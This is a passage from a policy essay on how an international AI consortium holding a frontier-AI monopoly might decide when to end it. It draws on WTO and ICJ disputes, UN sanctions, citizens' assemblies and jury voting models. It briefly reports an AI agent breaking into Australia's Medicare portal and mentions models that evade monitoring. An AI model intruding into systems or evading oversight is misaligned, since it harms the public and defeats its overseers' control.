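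Another issue was how much new evidence should reopen an old finding. The panel that first heard the case had required a "critical mass" of evidence that challenged fundamental scientific knowledge. The Europeans had cited a test 100 times more sensitive than older ones. It found that children before puberty had less natural oestradiol, one of the six hormones, than scientists had assumed, so hormones from meat might affect them more. One scientist called such tests a "quantum leap", while another questioned whether researchers had validated this one.

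The Appellate Body thought the panel had set the threshold too high, and that new evidence need only cast doubt on whether the existing research still allows an objective assessment of the risk. The founders of an AI consortium would need a similar rule for reopening both certificates and refusals. Opponents could restart the process indefinitely if any new failure of a safety method were enough, but the consortium could ignore a serious warning if the rule required a revolution in computer science.

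The Appellate Body also found that the institutional affiliations of two scientists who had advised the panel compromised its independence. The Europeans took this to mean that when a state challenges an international standard, the scientists who worked on it should not advise the judges. An AI court would struggle to follow this principle, because under a monopoly most people with recent experience of frontier systems would have worked for the consortium.

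The Appellate Body did not decide whether the European ban was justified. The panel had made too many errors and the facts were too contested, so the Appellate Body was "unable to complete the analysis". It recommended new proceedings, and the authorisation to retaliate stayed in force in the meantime. A court, like a divided committee, may fail to reach an answer, and the existing arrangement then continues.

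The table compares the three cases. The time for the hormones case runs from the request for consultations.

| Dispute | Main test | Time to ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulp mills | Had Argentina proved that Uruguay broke the treaty? | 3 years 11 months | Failure to notify proved, pollution not proved |
| Whaling | Were the programme's design and implementation reasonable in relation to its stated objectives? | 3 years 10 months | Japan had to revoke its permits |
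| Hormones | Had the new European measure cured the fault in the old one? | 3 years 11 months | No answer, and retaliation remained authorised |

#### When the science is not in dispute

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' legal duties concerning climate change. The court relied heavily on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the participating governments largely accepted as the best available science. The judges could therefore concentrate on what the law required.

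This suggests that a court could act on a clear finding from a trusted panel. It is weak evidence that judges could resolve a dispute between AI experts, who still disagree about how likely extreme risks are. An advisory opinion also does not bind states, so it would not be enough to end a ban.

### Consent and secret evidence

International courts can judge only states that have agreed to their authority. In the whaling case, Australia and Japan had both made general declarations accepting the International Court of Justice's authority. Japan nevertheless argued that the case fell under an exception in Australia's declaration for disputes about maritime boundaries. The judges unanimously rejected this argument, but both sides had to argue the point first.

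Such declarations would be a poor basis for an AI court. Australia could withdraw its declaration at any time by giving notice. The United States withdrew its own general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. The founders would have to write the court's authority into the agreement, so that a member could not reject the court and keep the other benefits of membership. Some governments might then refuse to join, as they might if a scientific panel had binding powers.

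Secret evidence would be harder for a court to handle. In the whaling case, the court published the written arguments and the experts' statements when the hearings opened. An AI consortium could not safely publish details of how its models evade monitoring or help hackers. If the judges heard such evidence in private, the states bringing the case might be unable to answer it.

The International Court of Justice has sometimes consulted specialists privately. Its registrar has described them as temporary staff who swear confidentiality and whose conclusions the court never publishes. Al-Khasawneh and Simma call them "experts fantômes" (phantom experts) and object to their use in complex scientific disputes because the parties cannot comment on their advice. Experts with security clearance could create the same problem in an AI case. The founders could let each side appoint cleared lawyers and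 scientists to see the evidence and challenge it in a closed hearing.

The consortium might also refuse to hand over evidence. Judges could respond by assuming that the withheld evidence would have hurt the consortium's case. This would discourage a director from hiding results that favoured ending the monopoly. But if the consortium was withholding proof of a real danger for security reasons, the assumption could lead the court to end the monopoly when it should not. Letting the court send its own inspectors would be safer.

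### Four years to a ruling

A wait of almost four years would make the court less useful in a field that changes as quickly as AI. The experts would be describing systems that developers had replaced long before, and the panel's finding might be out of date before the judges ruled on it.

The agreement would also have to specify whether the ban stays in force until the court rules. If it did, any state could delay opening for years by suing, even with a weak case. If the ban ended immediately, outside laboratories could train and release frontier systems, and no one could recall them if the court later ruled against opening.

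The founders could suspend an opening for a short fixed period, such as 90 days, and require the court to rule within it. The court could realistically meet that deadline if the complaint was that a vote had been held without the required notice. A dispute about whether a safety method worked would be much harder to settle in time, because it would need expert reports, replies and cross-examination. Judges could order a longer suspension if the complaint seemed strong and the possible harm irreversible. This would disadvantage the states that wanted to open, but delay is usually less dangerous than the harm the suspension is meant to prevent.

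### Enforcement and a court without judges

The court's ruling against Japan was binding and allowed no appeal, but it covered only the permits for JARPA II. Payne (2014) points out in *Australia v. Japan* that the decision did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future whaling that met the treaty's requirements. Norway and Iceland could also continue whaling, because they had objected to the moratorium and it did not bind them. Japan left the whaling treaty in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

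Some of an AI court's rulings would be easier to enforce than others. The agreement could make the international ban lapse automatically once the court confirmed that the conditions for opening had been met. Governments that disagreed could still keep their own companies out of frontier AI, but they would have no right to punish laboratories elsewhere. A ruling that exclusivity must continue would need much more support from member governments. If the United States had already licensed its laboratories, for example, the judges could not shut down the data centres, and the other members would have to decide whether to impose sanctions.

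A government can also disable a court by preventing the appointment of judges. WTO members choose the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The United States repeatedly blocked appointments, accusing the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers. By December 2019 the body had fewer than the three judges needed to hear an appeal. A losing state could then prevent a final decision by appealing.

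If an AI consortium's ban ended only when a court confirmed that its conditions had been met, one member could preserve the monopoly by leaving the court without judges, which would be another reverse veto. The founders could let judges stay in office until their successors arrived, or let a supermajority make appointments after a deadline. Neither rule would stop a powerful member from ignoring the court, but that member would have to break the agreement openly instead of using its procedures to block a ruling.

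### A narrower role

These limits make a court a poor choice to decide whether frontier AI is safe enough to open. They matter less if the court only checks how another body made the decision. In the pulp mills case, Al-Khasawneh and Simma rejected the court's handling of the science but agreed that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina. Judges could establish the failure from the treaty and the record of what each government did, without understanding the chemistry of the river.

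The simplest complaints would concern missed deadlines. If the agreement required a review by a certain date and the consortium's director never called it, the court could order one. It could also order a vote that member states had postponed without authority. The judges would need to check only the dates in the agreement and perhaps a few documents, so they could rule within weeks.

Undisclosed conflicts of interest would take longer to investigate, but courts often handle them. If a panel member had concealed shares in a company that planned to enter frontier AI, the judges could cancel the panel's report and require a new assessment without that member. The agreement should specify which connections disqualify an expert, because the hormones case suggests that a dispute over affiliations can undo years of work.

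Bad faith is harder to prove, since few governments record an improper motive. In the whaling case, the court set aside individual officials' intentions and considered whether the programme made sense for its stated purpose. An AI court could similarly require the certifying body to publish its reasons, then compare them with the evidence the body had. If a majority of the body said it was keeping the ban because inspections were inadequate, but had never discussed a report it received that found them adequate, the judges could order the body to reconsider.

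The court would normally return a flawed decision to the certifying body instead of issuing or refusing the certificate itself. A determined majority could then make the same decision and document it better. But it would have to address the evidence it had ignored, and other states could use its responses in the next vote.

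## States and publics outside the consortium

An AI court would mostly serve the consortium's members, since they would be the states that had accepted its authority. If nine states founded the consortium, most of the world's people would live outside it. They would share the danger if the founders ended exclusivity too early, and their companies could not build frontier AI while exclusivity lasted.

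The argument for giving states and publics outside the consortium a say rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone a decision affects should have some influence over it. The same principle supports equal votes among members, since a country's exposure to dangerous AI does not depend on how much it paid. Nor does it depend on whether the country joined. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

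The founders would also have a practical reason to listen to outside states, since a treaty does not normally bind a state that has not joined it. The founders could threaten these states with sanctions or refuse to sell them chips, but a state with some say in when the ban ended would have more reason to respect it.

The principle could justify giving outsiders anything from a hearing to a veto. How much influence is enough depends partly on what they want.

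### Safety, access and the freedom to build

Three hypothetical countries outside the consortium could respond differently if the founders proposed to end the monopoly in the sixth year. The first fears an accident above all and would object. The second has no AI industry and wants affordable models for its clinics. It would support the proposal if it expected competition to lower prices, but might prefer the monopoly if the consortium already supplied models cheaply. The third would welcome the proposal because one of its companies has the chips and engineers to train a frontier system as soon as the ban ends.

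Europeans who want to build their own AI are in a similar position to the third country. In Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), the campaign group Eumans objects to development "on terms set almost entirely by a handful of companies and two governments". Replacing those companies with a consortium of nine governments would not meet this objection if Europe still had to accept terms set by others.

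Access to AI and the freedom to build it are separate interests, but a country that distrusts its supplier may want the freedom to build so that it can secure access. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of whether to rely on foreign AI as one between dependency and weakness. A state that relies on it risks having its data copied or its service cut off, while a state that avoids it may fall behind economically and militarily. A monopoly would make dependency worse, because a customer that quarrelled with the consortium would have no other frontier supplier.

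Forethought's draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" does the most to give outside countries access. Countries in good standing could use the consortium's AI and would divide 10 per cent of its equity, half equally and half by population. If all 184 United Nations members other than the nine founders qualified, a country with 1 per cent of their combined population would receive about 0.08 per cent of the consortium's equity, and India, with roughly a fifth, would receive about 1 per cent. Even India would have no board seat unless it also invested.

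The draft therefore treats most of the world as customers and minor shareholders. Their dividends would depend on the consortium's profits, so they would have a slight financial reason to want the monopoly to last. They would have no comparable way to object if the founders wanted to end it too early.

### A rival project as a bargaining chip

Abecassis and colleagues, researchers connected with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and several other institutes, propose that countries outside the two leading AI powers build frontier systems together. Their blueprint is for "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computers but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, compared with 231,000 for China and more than a million for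 the United States.

The bridge powers are better supplied with researchers. Of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That number overstates the bridge powers' supply because it includes people who have moved to American laboratories and would have to be willing to come back.

The blueprint leaves the choice of member states and the voting rule to the founders. It suggests several levels of participation, from founding member to research partner. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff. They might all receive the same licensing rights, or rights in proportion to their contributions. Appointed managers would run the project, overseen by member states, because slow consensus-building has held back some earlier multinational projects.

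Abecassis and colleagues expect the project to strengthen its members in negotiations even if it never takes the lead. In negotiations over a monopoly, this leverage would be greatest before the ban began, when the bridge powers could still refuse to stop training unless the consortium's founders gave them a vote on when exclusivity ended. Once they had stopped, their engineers would leave and their chips would age, so they would have little power to enforce a promise to discuss voting rights later.

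Three things weaken the threat. The first training runs would depend on American chips, which Washington could withhold. The project would also be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues forecast that a leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, although they warn that such estimates are unreliable. The European Future AI Initiative has just over a billion euros for its whole first phase. Finally, Forethought's nine founders include Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which a bridge-power project would badly need. If they joined the consortium, the countries left outside would have much less to bargain with.

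Outsiders would keep another form of leverage after the ban began, because the consortium would want to sell to them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union to act together. These countries would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accepted safety tests and independent audits. The same countries could refuse to buy from a consortium that ignored their views on exclusivity. But they could not switch to another supplier, as they can today, so a boycott would leave their own hospitals and businesses without frontier AI.

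### The leaders' call at the United Nations

On 21 September 2026, political leaders published a joint statement at the United Nations. It is titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the website of the President of Finland. The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and they ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

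The signatories want this done without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but they do not mention a right to build frontier systems. Their text covers two of the three interests, and governments that agree on it could still vote differently on whether to end a monopoly.

The world leaders' call for global oversight of frontier AI has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it does not create an agency or specify the thresholds. An institution that brought governments together when AI became more dangerous could also do so when a consortium proposed to open, but that would not give them a vote on the proposal. Neither the United States nor China signed the call, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, and Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement*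 for the Future of Life Institute, reports that the following day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore require international cooperation. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa also signed, so concern about frontier AI extends beyond rich countries. But neither India's government nor any in Latin America was among the original signatories.

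Görgen, whose essay takes the side of the Global South, objects to who makes the decisions. In late September, American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, while the largest laboratories were planning their own standards body. He describes the rest of the world as "absent from the meetings where these decisions were made". His complaint is more about authority than caution, so a consortium would not resolve it by consulting developing countries only about the price of its products.

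### A citizens' assembly as a credible witness

Governments may represent their publics badly, and some do not answer to voters at all. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, want to involve citizens directly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both governments and AI laboratories.

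They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, while each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will chase the hare. The stag is a pace slow enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is the lead a company or country gains by racing on.

Suppose hunters who all stay to hunt a stag each get a share worth 4. A hunter who leaves gets a hare worth 3, and if anyone leaves, those who stay get nothing. With one partner, a hunter should stay if the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to stay. With ten partners who decide independently, each would have to be more than 97 per cent likely to stay. Ending an AI monopoly would increase the number of parties that must cooperate, so it would require much more trust than a deal between two governments.

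Landemore and Tang argue that trust on this scale requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which would help with verification. But the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply. Competitors therefore have reason to doubt a favourable report, and rival governments have even more reason. Evaluators hired by a consortium to determine whether the danger had passed would face the same suspicion.

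The argument depends on nobody preferring the hare to the stag. A government that expected permanent dominance from winning the race might value the hare at 5. It would then leave the hunt even if it trusted everyone else completely, so no witness could change its mind.

An assembly would also have to rely on experts for its facts. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that diagnosing a technical failure takes specialised knowledge that assemblies usually lack, and that giving them the necessary information could be dangerous. Citizens are better placed to develop norms about safety and responsibility. For certification, this suggests that a scientific panel should estimate the chance of catastrophe and an assembly could then say whether people would accept that risk, although a rival that distrusted the panel's estimate would still distrust the result.

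#### Selection and powers

Taiwan's 2024 assembly on fraudulent online advertisements shows how random selection can work in one country. Tang recounts that the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what should be done, then chose 447 people representative of the population. They met in groups of ten, and a proposal went forward only if its author persuaded the other nine.

A worldwide assembly would have to choose between allocating seats by population and allocating them by country. In a random sample of 1,000 people, about 350 would come from India and China and about 40 from the United States. A country of 800,000 would, on average, have a member in only one assembly out of ten. The US government might also doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. Reserving seats for every country, however, would leave most of humanity underrepresented. Either choice could undermine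 the trust that the assembly mainly exists to build.

In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* set out a separate plan for a worldwide agreement on what AI should and should not do. Online, AI models would first consult very large numbers of people, and people would then deliberate with each other. Local and national assemblies would follow. Finally, a global assembly convened by the United Nations could ratify, amend or replace the earlier results. Landemore would report regional differences instead of averaging them. She expects, for instance, more emphasis on privacy and precaution in the West, and more on development and control over data in Africa and India.

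Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the outcome would carry weight through reputation and political pressure, and no court could enforce it. That may be enough for general principles, but a consortium that profited from its monopoly could ignore a non-binding verdict on certification unless the agreement required member states to wait for the verdict and respond to it before voting.

### What earlier assemblies achieved

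Organisers have convened large, varied groups across borders. According to Landemore, Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and its 2023 and 2024 forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000 participants. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) notes that the Conference on the Future of Europe used four panels of 200 citizens each. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which favours random selection for the oversight of AGI, reports about 2,000 participants in ten European panels.

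These numbers show that such meetings are possible, but they are little evidence of whether anyone obeys them. Landemore herself describes Meta's AI forums as one-off pilots that measured sentiment. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from about 1,000 Americans, and it was less biased than the standard version in some areas. But a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts, again wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026.

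Taiwan offers the best evidence that an assembly can have an effect. Tang reports that 85 per cent of the assembly agreed to the final package and that the rest could live with it. Several parties then supported it in the legislature, and advertisements impersonating other people fell by 94 per cent within a year. Tang is a former minister who championed the method, however, and the fall may have had other causes. Taiwan also had a legislature that could act on the proposals, and there is no equivalent at the global level.

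Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argue that a worldwide citizens' assembly could bring public voices into decisions about AI. Organisers were still setting one up in March 2025, with climate change as its initial focus.

Some scholars doubt that occasional assemblies are the right place to start. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on random selection and deliberation, and recommends studying the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. An assembly that disbands after giving its verdict cannot organise protests or vote a government out, so parties and campaigners would have to take up its recommendation to end or keep a monopoly.

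### Four ways to give outsiders a voice

The founders could consult outsiders, give them seats on the scientific panel, require a majority of them to consent, or let the UN General Assembly vote. The table applies these options to nine founders and the 184 other UN members. It assumes that outsiders choose four of the panel's 12 experts, that every state votes, and that a General Assembly decision needs a two-thirds majority.

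| Form of voice | Support needed | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | None | Put their objections on record |
| Seats on the panel | 4 of 12 experts | See the evidence and publish a dissent |
| Separate majority of non-members | 93 of 184 states | Stop an opening they consider unsafe |
| General Assembly vote | 129 of 193 states | Outvote all nine founders |

Consultation is the easiest way to arrange for outside states and publics to be involved. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, wants community assemblies to be central to the process. Consultation would be more useful if outsiders could see the evidence in time to respond and the founders had to explain why they rejected an objection.

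Seats on the panel would help with that problem. An expert from Kenya could ask whether a safety method worked on the cheaper equipment that laboratories there might use. But the expert would not represent Kenya's government and might be unable to tell it about secret results.

Requiring a separate majority of outside states would work like the Montreal Protocol's double majority, except that one of the two groups has not joined the agreement. Even Article 155 of the seabed treaty, which could bind a dissenting minority, gave votes only to parties. Founders who had spent billions would resist giving a veto to states that had not contributed money, though those states would bear much of the harm from a mistake.

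The nine founders would be a small minority in a General Assembly vote. The agreement would have to give the vote legal effect, since the Assembly cannot normally order states to change their laws. Few governments with frontier laboratories would sign such an agreement, least of all the United States under a president who rejects international governance of AI.

### Deadlock and the price of a vote

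Giving outsiders a say could cause deadlock or let states eager for access force an early opening, but these risks come from different rules. If outsiders' consent is necessary but not sufficient, they can delay an opening but not cause one. If their vote is sufficient but founders can also open without them, the risk is an early opening rather than deadlock. A rule creates both risks only if it gives outsiders both powers.

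Requiring consent is therefore safer for founders who mainly fear the monopoly ending too early, but it exposes the decision to bargaining. Whatever their views on safety, a group of 92 non-members could block a majority until the founders offered cheaper AI. The consortium could also preserve its monopoly by offering 92 small countries generous terms to refuse consent, and many of them might cost very little to persuade.

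The founders could reduce both temptations by settling access separately. If the agreement guaranteed every country service on published terms, however it voted, a state that wanted AI for its clinics would not need to end the monopoly to get it. The guarantee would have to survive political quarrels. Keeping copies of the models in several regions might help, although each copy would give thieves another target.

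Countries that want to build their own AI would remain dissatisfied, and access to the consortium's AI cannot compensate them for a ban that is no longer justified. They need the power to force a decision on ending the ban more than the power to make that decision. For example, a third of non-members could have the right to demand a new assessment by the panel and a vote by the consortium within six months.

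Outsiders who fear an early opening need a stronger safeguard, because they cannot protect themselves from systems built abroad. The founders might let a majority of non-members suspend an opening for a year while the panel examined their objections. Non-members would then have time to persuade the consortium's members, but neither they nor anyone who bought their votes could keep the monopoly in place forever.

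## Whether disagreement should keep the monopoly closed or end it

A year's suspension would give non-members time to argue, but the consortium's members might be just as divided over whether to open or wait when it ended. If neither side had enough votes, the default rule would determine whether exclusivity continued.

People who mainly fear an accident want disagreement to keep the monopoly in force, while those who mainly fear that whoever controls the consortium will never give up power want disagreement to end it. Both groups can accept the same evidence about AI safety and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how much harm waiting would do.

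### The cost of another year

The threshold for a scientific panel applies to voters too. Opening does less expected harm than staying closed when *p*, the probability that opening would be safe, exceeds *E* / (*E* + *L*), where *E* is the harm from opening too early and *L* is the harm from opening too late. If opening too early is 99 times as bad as opening too late, the threshold is 99 / (99 + 1), or 99 per cent.

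That ratio depends on what *L* includes. Someone who expects the consortium to open next year, if not now, will count only a year of lost research and competition. Someone who fears a permanent concentration of power will also count the chance that, after another year, nobody will be able to end the monopoly. By then, the consortium's AI might give one government or a small group of managers enough military and economic strength to ignore a vote.

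A permanent monopoly would do harm whether or not other laboratories could have developed AI safely, so it needs a separate term. Let *q* be the chance that another year makes the monopoly permanent, and *D* the harm if it does. Leaving aside the smaller losses from waiting, opening is the less harmful choice when (1 − *p*) × *E* is smaller than *q* × *D*, or

*p* > 1 − *q* × *D* / *E*.

If a permanent monopoly would be as bad as the catastrophe that early opening might cause, *D* equals *E* and the threshold is 1 − *q*. Someone who puts *q* at 1 per cent would want to be 99 per cent sure before opening, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent would open at 80 per cent. The formula assumes that opening removes the danger of a permanent monopoly, but one company might win the resulting competition and become just as powerful.

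### Nine votes

A vote combines the judgements of people who cannot observe *p* directly. Suppose that each of the nine members judges correctly 80 per cent of the time and that their mistakes are independent. If opening is unsafe, the chance that exactly *k* members wrongly vote for it is

C(9, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(9 − *k*),

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. Adding these chances for every *k* that meets the required majority gives the risk of opening wrongly. The same method, with 0.2 and 0.8 exchanged, gives the risk of staying closed wrongly.

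| Votes needed to open | Chance of opening if unsafe | Chance of staying closed if safe | Probability of safety if exactly that many vote to open |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 8.6% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26.2% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 56.4% | 99.99% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 86.6% | 99.9996% |

The last column assumes that the members considered safety and danger equally likely before they looked at the evidence. A member is four times as likely to vote to open if opening is safe as if it is dangerous, so each vote to open multiplies the odds of safety by four, and each vote against divides them by four. With six votes for and three against, the odds of safety are 4³ to 1, or 64 to 1.

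Founders could use that column to choose a majority. If early opening is nine times as bad as late opening, they need to be 90 per cent sure that the technology is safe, and six votes are enough. If it is 99 or even 999 times as bad, they need seven. Unanimity is right only if founders consider early opening more than 16,000 times as bad, and it would keep a safe technology closed in nearly seven cases out of eight.

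Members who begin with stronger doubts need more votes to overcome them. If they initially put the chance of safety at 1 per cent, seven votes raise it only to about 91 per cent, and a 99 per cent standard requires eight.

#### Shared evidence

The members of a real consortium would rely on many of the same tests, so their mistakes would not be independent. If the consortium's reports misled all nine members in one case out of ten, and each member judged correctly eight times out of nine when the report was sound, each member would still be right 80 per cent of the time.

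A five-vote rule now wrongly ends the monopoly in 10.1 per cent of unsafe cases, and a unanimity rule does so in 10.0 per cent. The four extra votes give almost no protection because a misleading report leads all the voters to make the same mistake. Yet they raise the chance of wrongly keeping the monopoly closed from 10.1 to 68.8 per cent. Founders in this position would gain more from paying for a second, independent set of tests than from requiring more votes.

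*When Consensus Acquits* takes this argument further for courts whose judges may be under someone's control. A unanimous court may have seen overwhelming evidence or may be corrupt, and an observer can hardly tell which, so a single dissent makes a conviction more believable. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. An AI consortium is unlikely to refuse to open the monopoly just because the vote to open it was unanimous, but it could order an outside check of the evidence after such a vote.

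#### Strategic votes

Many courts require a unanimous jury to convict because convicting an innocent person seems worse than acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By the threshold formula, that means convicting only when guilt is more than about 91 per cent likely. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that unanimity may protect innocent defendants less than people expect, because jurors may vote strategically.

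When opening requires a unanimous vote, a consortium member's vote changes the result only if the other eight have voted to open. If those eight voted according to their own evidence, a member whose own tests suggest danger has eight favourable results to weigh against one unfavourable result. If the odds of safety start even and each result shifts them by a factor of four, the combined odds are 4⁷, or about 16,000 to 1. A member who requires 99 per cent confidence should then vote to open despite its own tests. But the other members can reason in the same way, so their votes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

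The model's equilibrium is the pattern of voting from which no member would gain by departing. Members with favourable evidence always vote to open, and members with unfavourable evidence do so with some probability *s*. With nine members, 80 per cent accuracy and even initial odds, *s* satisfies

[(0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.2 + 0.8*s*)]⁸ = 4 × *E* / *L*.

*s* is about 46 per cent if early opening is nine times as bad as late opening, and about 25 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The table compares unanimity with the majorities chosen earlier, under which members do best by following their own evidence.

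| Early opening compared with late | Votes needed | Opens if unsafe | Stays closed if safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 times as bad | 6 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 9 times as bad | 9 | 0.6% | 64.0% |
| 99 times as bad | 7 | 0.03% | 26.2% |
| 99 times as bad | 9 | 0.03% | 76.7% |

In the first comparison, unanimity is worse on both counts. In the second, it is no better than requiring seven votes at preventing early opening, and it makes late opening almost three times as likely. A larger consortium would not solve the problem. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* explains that in this model, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity does not approach zero as the number of jurors grows.

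The result depends on how closely the model resembles a real decision. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) separately adds mistrials and limited discussion among jurors to such models. Under fairly general conditions, each change makes it rational for jurors to vote honestly, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Consortium members would certainly talk before voting, which weakens the case against unanimity. The argument from mistrials is harder to apply to a consortium, because a split jury neither convicts nor acquits, whereas a split consortium would leave the ban in force while it arranged another assessment.

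*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the model predicts. The groups' final decisions fit the model less well. Strategic voting is therefore a real possibility, but the error rates in the table are only illustrations.

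### What a veto does

In a vote between two options, choosing the default and choosing the required majority are the same choice. If exclusivity lapses unless six of the nine members renew it, any four can end it. If members judge independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, they would end it in 8.6 per cent of unsafe cases and keep it in 0.3 per cent of safe ones. If renewal needed all nine votes, they would end it in 86.6 per cent of unsafe cases.

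A veto can keep a restriction in force or end it, depending on the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, one council member could keep the restrictions in force, and the United States could do the same with the ban in Forethought's treaty. Under Finke's plan, one signatory could end the restriction if extending it required unanimity. The United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto a decision, has experience both with measures that continue until it votes to end them and with measures that expire unless it votes to renew them.

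#### Iraq

Resolution 687 (1991) kept Iraq under sanctions until it had fully complied with its obligations to disarm, according to NTI's *United Nations Security Council (UNSC)*. The sanctions had no end date, so the council had to vote to lift or ease them. Any permanent member could block that vote, a power the legal scholar David Caron called a "reverse veto" in 1993. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) notes that the United States used this power to prevent the council from relaxing the sanctions.

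Vague conditions made it easier for a government to prolong the UN sanctions on Iraq. MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, points out that the resolutions referred to compliance with "all other relevant resolutions". Some council members thought this included a resolution on Iraq's treatment of its own population, which contained no precise test of compliance. A government that wanted the sanctions to continue could always point to a condition that Iraq had not clearly met. Most of the sanctions ended only in 2003, after the United States and its allies overthrew the Iraqi government.

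Caron proposed that each resolution should specify an easier voting procedure for ending it, such as a supermajority of the council with no veto. Other resolutions needed no further vote because they relied on a report from the Secretary-General. Sanctions under one resolution were to end a fixed time after he reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords, a fact anyone could check.

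This method fails if the condition becomes impossible to meet. Some sanctions on the Taliban were to end once the Secretary-General reported that the group had handed over Osama bin Laden. Galbraith observes that bin Laden's death made the handover impossible, although later resolutions had by then changed the sanctions. An AI agreement that required tests on a particular type of model could have the same problem if developers abandoned that type.

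#### Iran's date and finding

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran wanted to avoid relying on a finding that might never be made. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can issue a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), some officials preparing for the talks wanted to require this conclusion before the last sanctions ended. Others doubted that the agency could ever reach it, because Iran had so much to explain about its past.

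According to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*, the final agreement required the European Union to lift its remaining proliferation sanctions eight years after adoption day or when the IAEA reached the broader conclusion, whichever came first. Even without that conclusion, the sanctions were due to end after eight years.

United Nations restrictions on Iran's missile programme expired as scheduled on 18 October 2023, although Iran had been breaching the nuclear agreement since 2019. The head of the IAEA had warned in 2022 that his inspectors had "very limited visibility", according to USIP's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*. The European Union, however, kept its own sanctions, citing Iran's breaches.

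The restrictions therefore ended on schedule where they lapsed automatically, but not where governments had promised to lift them. Similarly, an AI consortium's international ban might expire on time while member governments kept their national bans, unless the national laws had the same expiry date.

#### The snapback

The United States and its allies also wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. Under an ordinary procedure they would have needed a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. The negotiators reversed the question that the council would vote on:

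1. A state taking part in the agreement tells the council that it believes another participant has significantly failed to meet its commitments.
2. The council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If the council adopts no such resolution, the old sanctions return.

Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step, so a single participant with a veto could start the process and make sure it succeeded. This mechanism, known as the snapback, was due to expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

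France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback process against Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, the Security Council failed to adopt a resolution preserving sanctions relief. It later rejected a proposal by Russia and China to extend the relief for six months, according to UN News' *Resolution to avoid 'snapback' of UN sanctions on Iran fails* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. This was three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. When a right is about to expire, its holder has a reason to use it instead of waiting for more evidence.

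Russia and China do not accept that the snapback was valid. They argue that the United States lost the right to use it by leaving the agreement in 2018, that the three European countries lost it through their own violations, and that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. The Europeans and the United States consider the sanctions binding.

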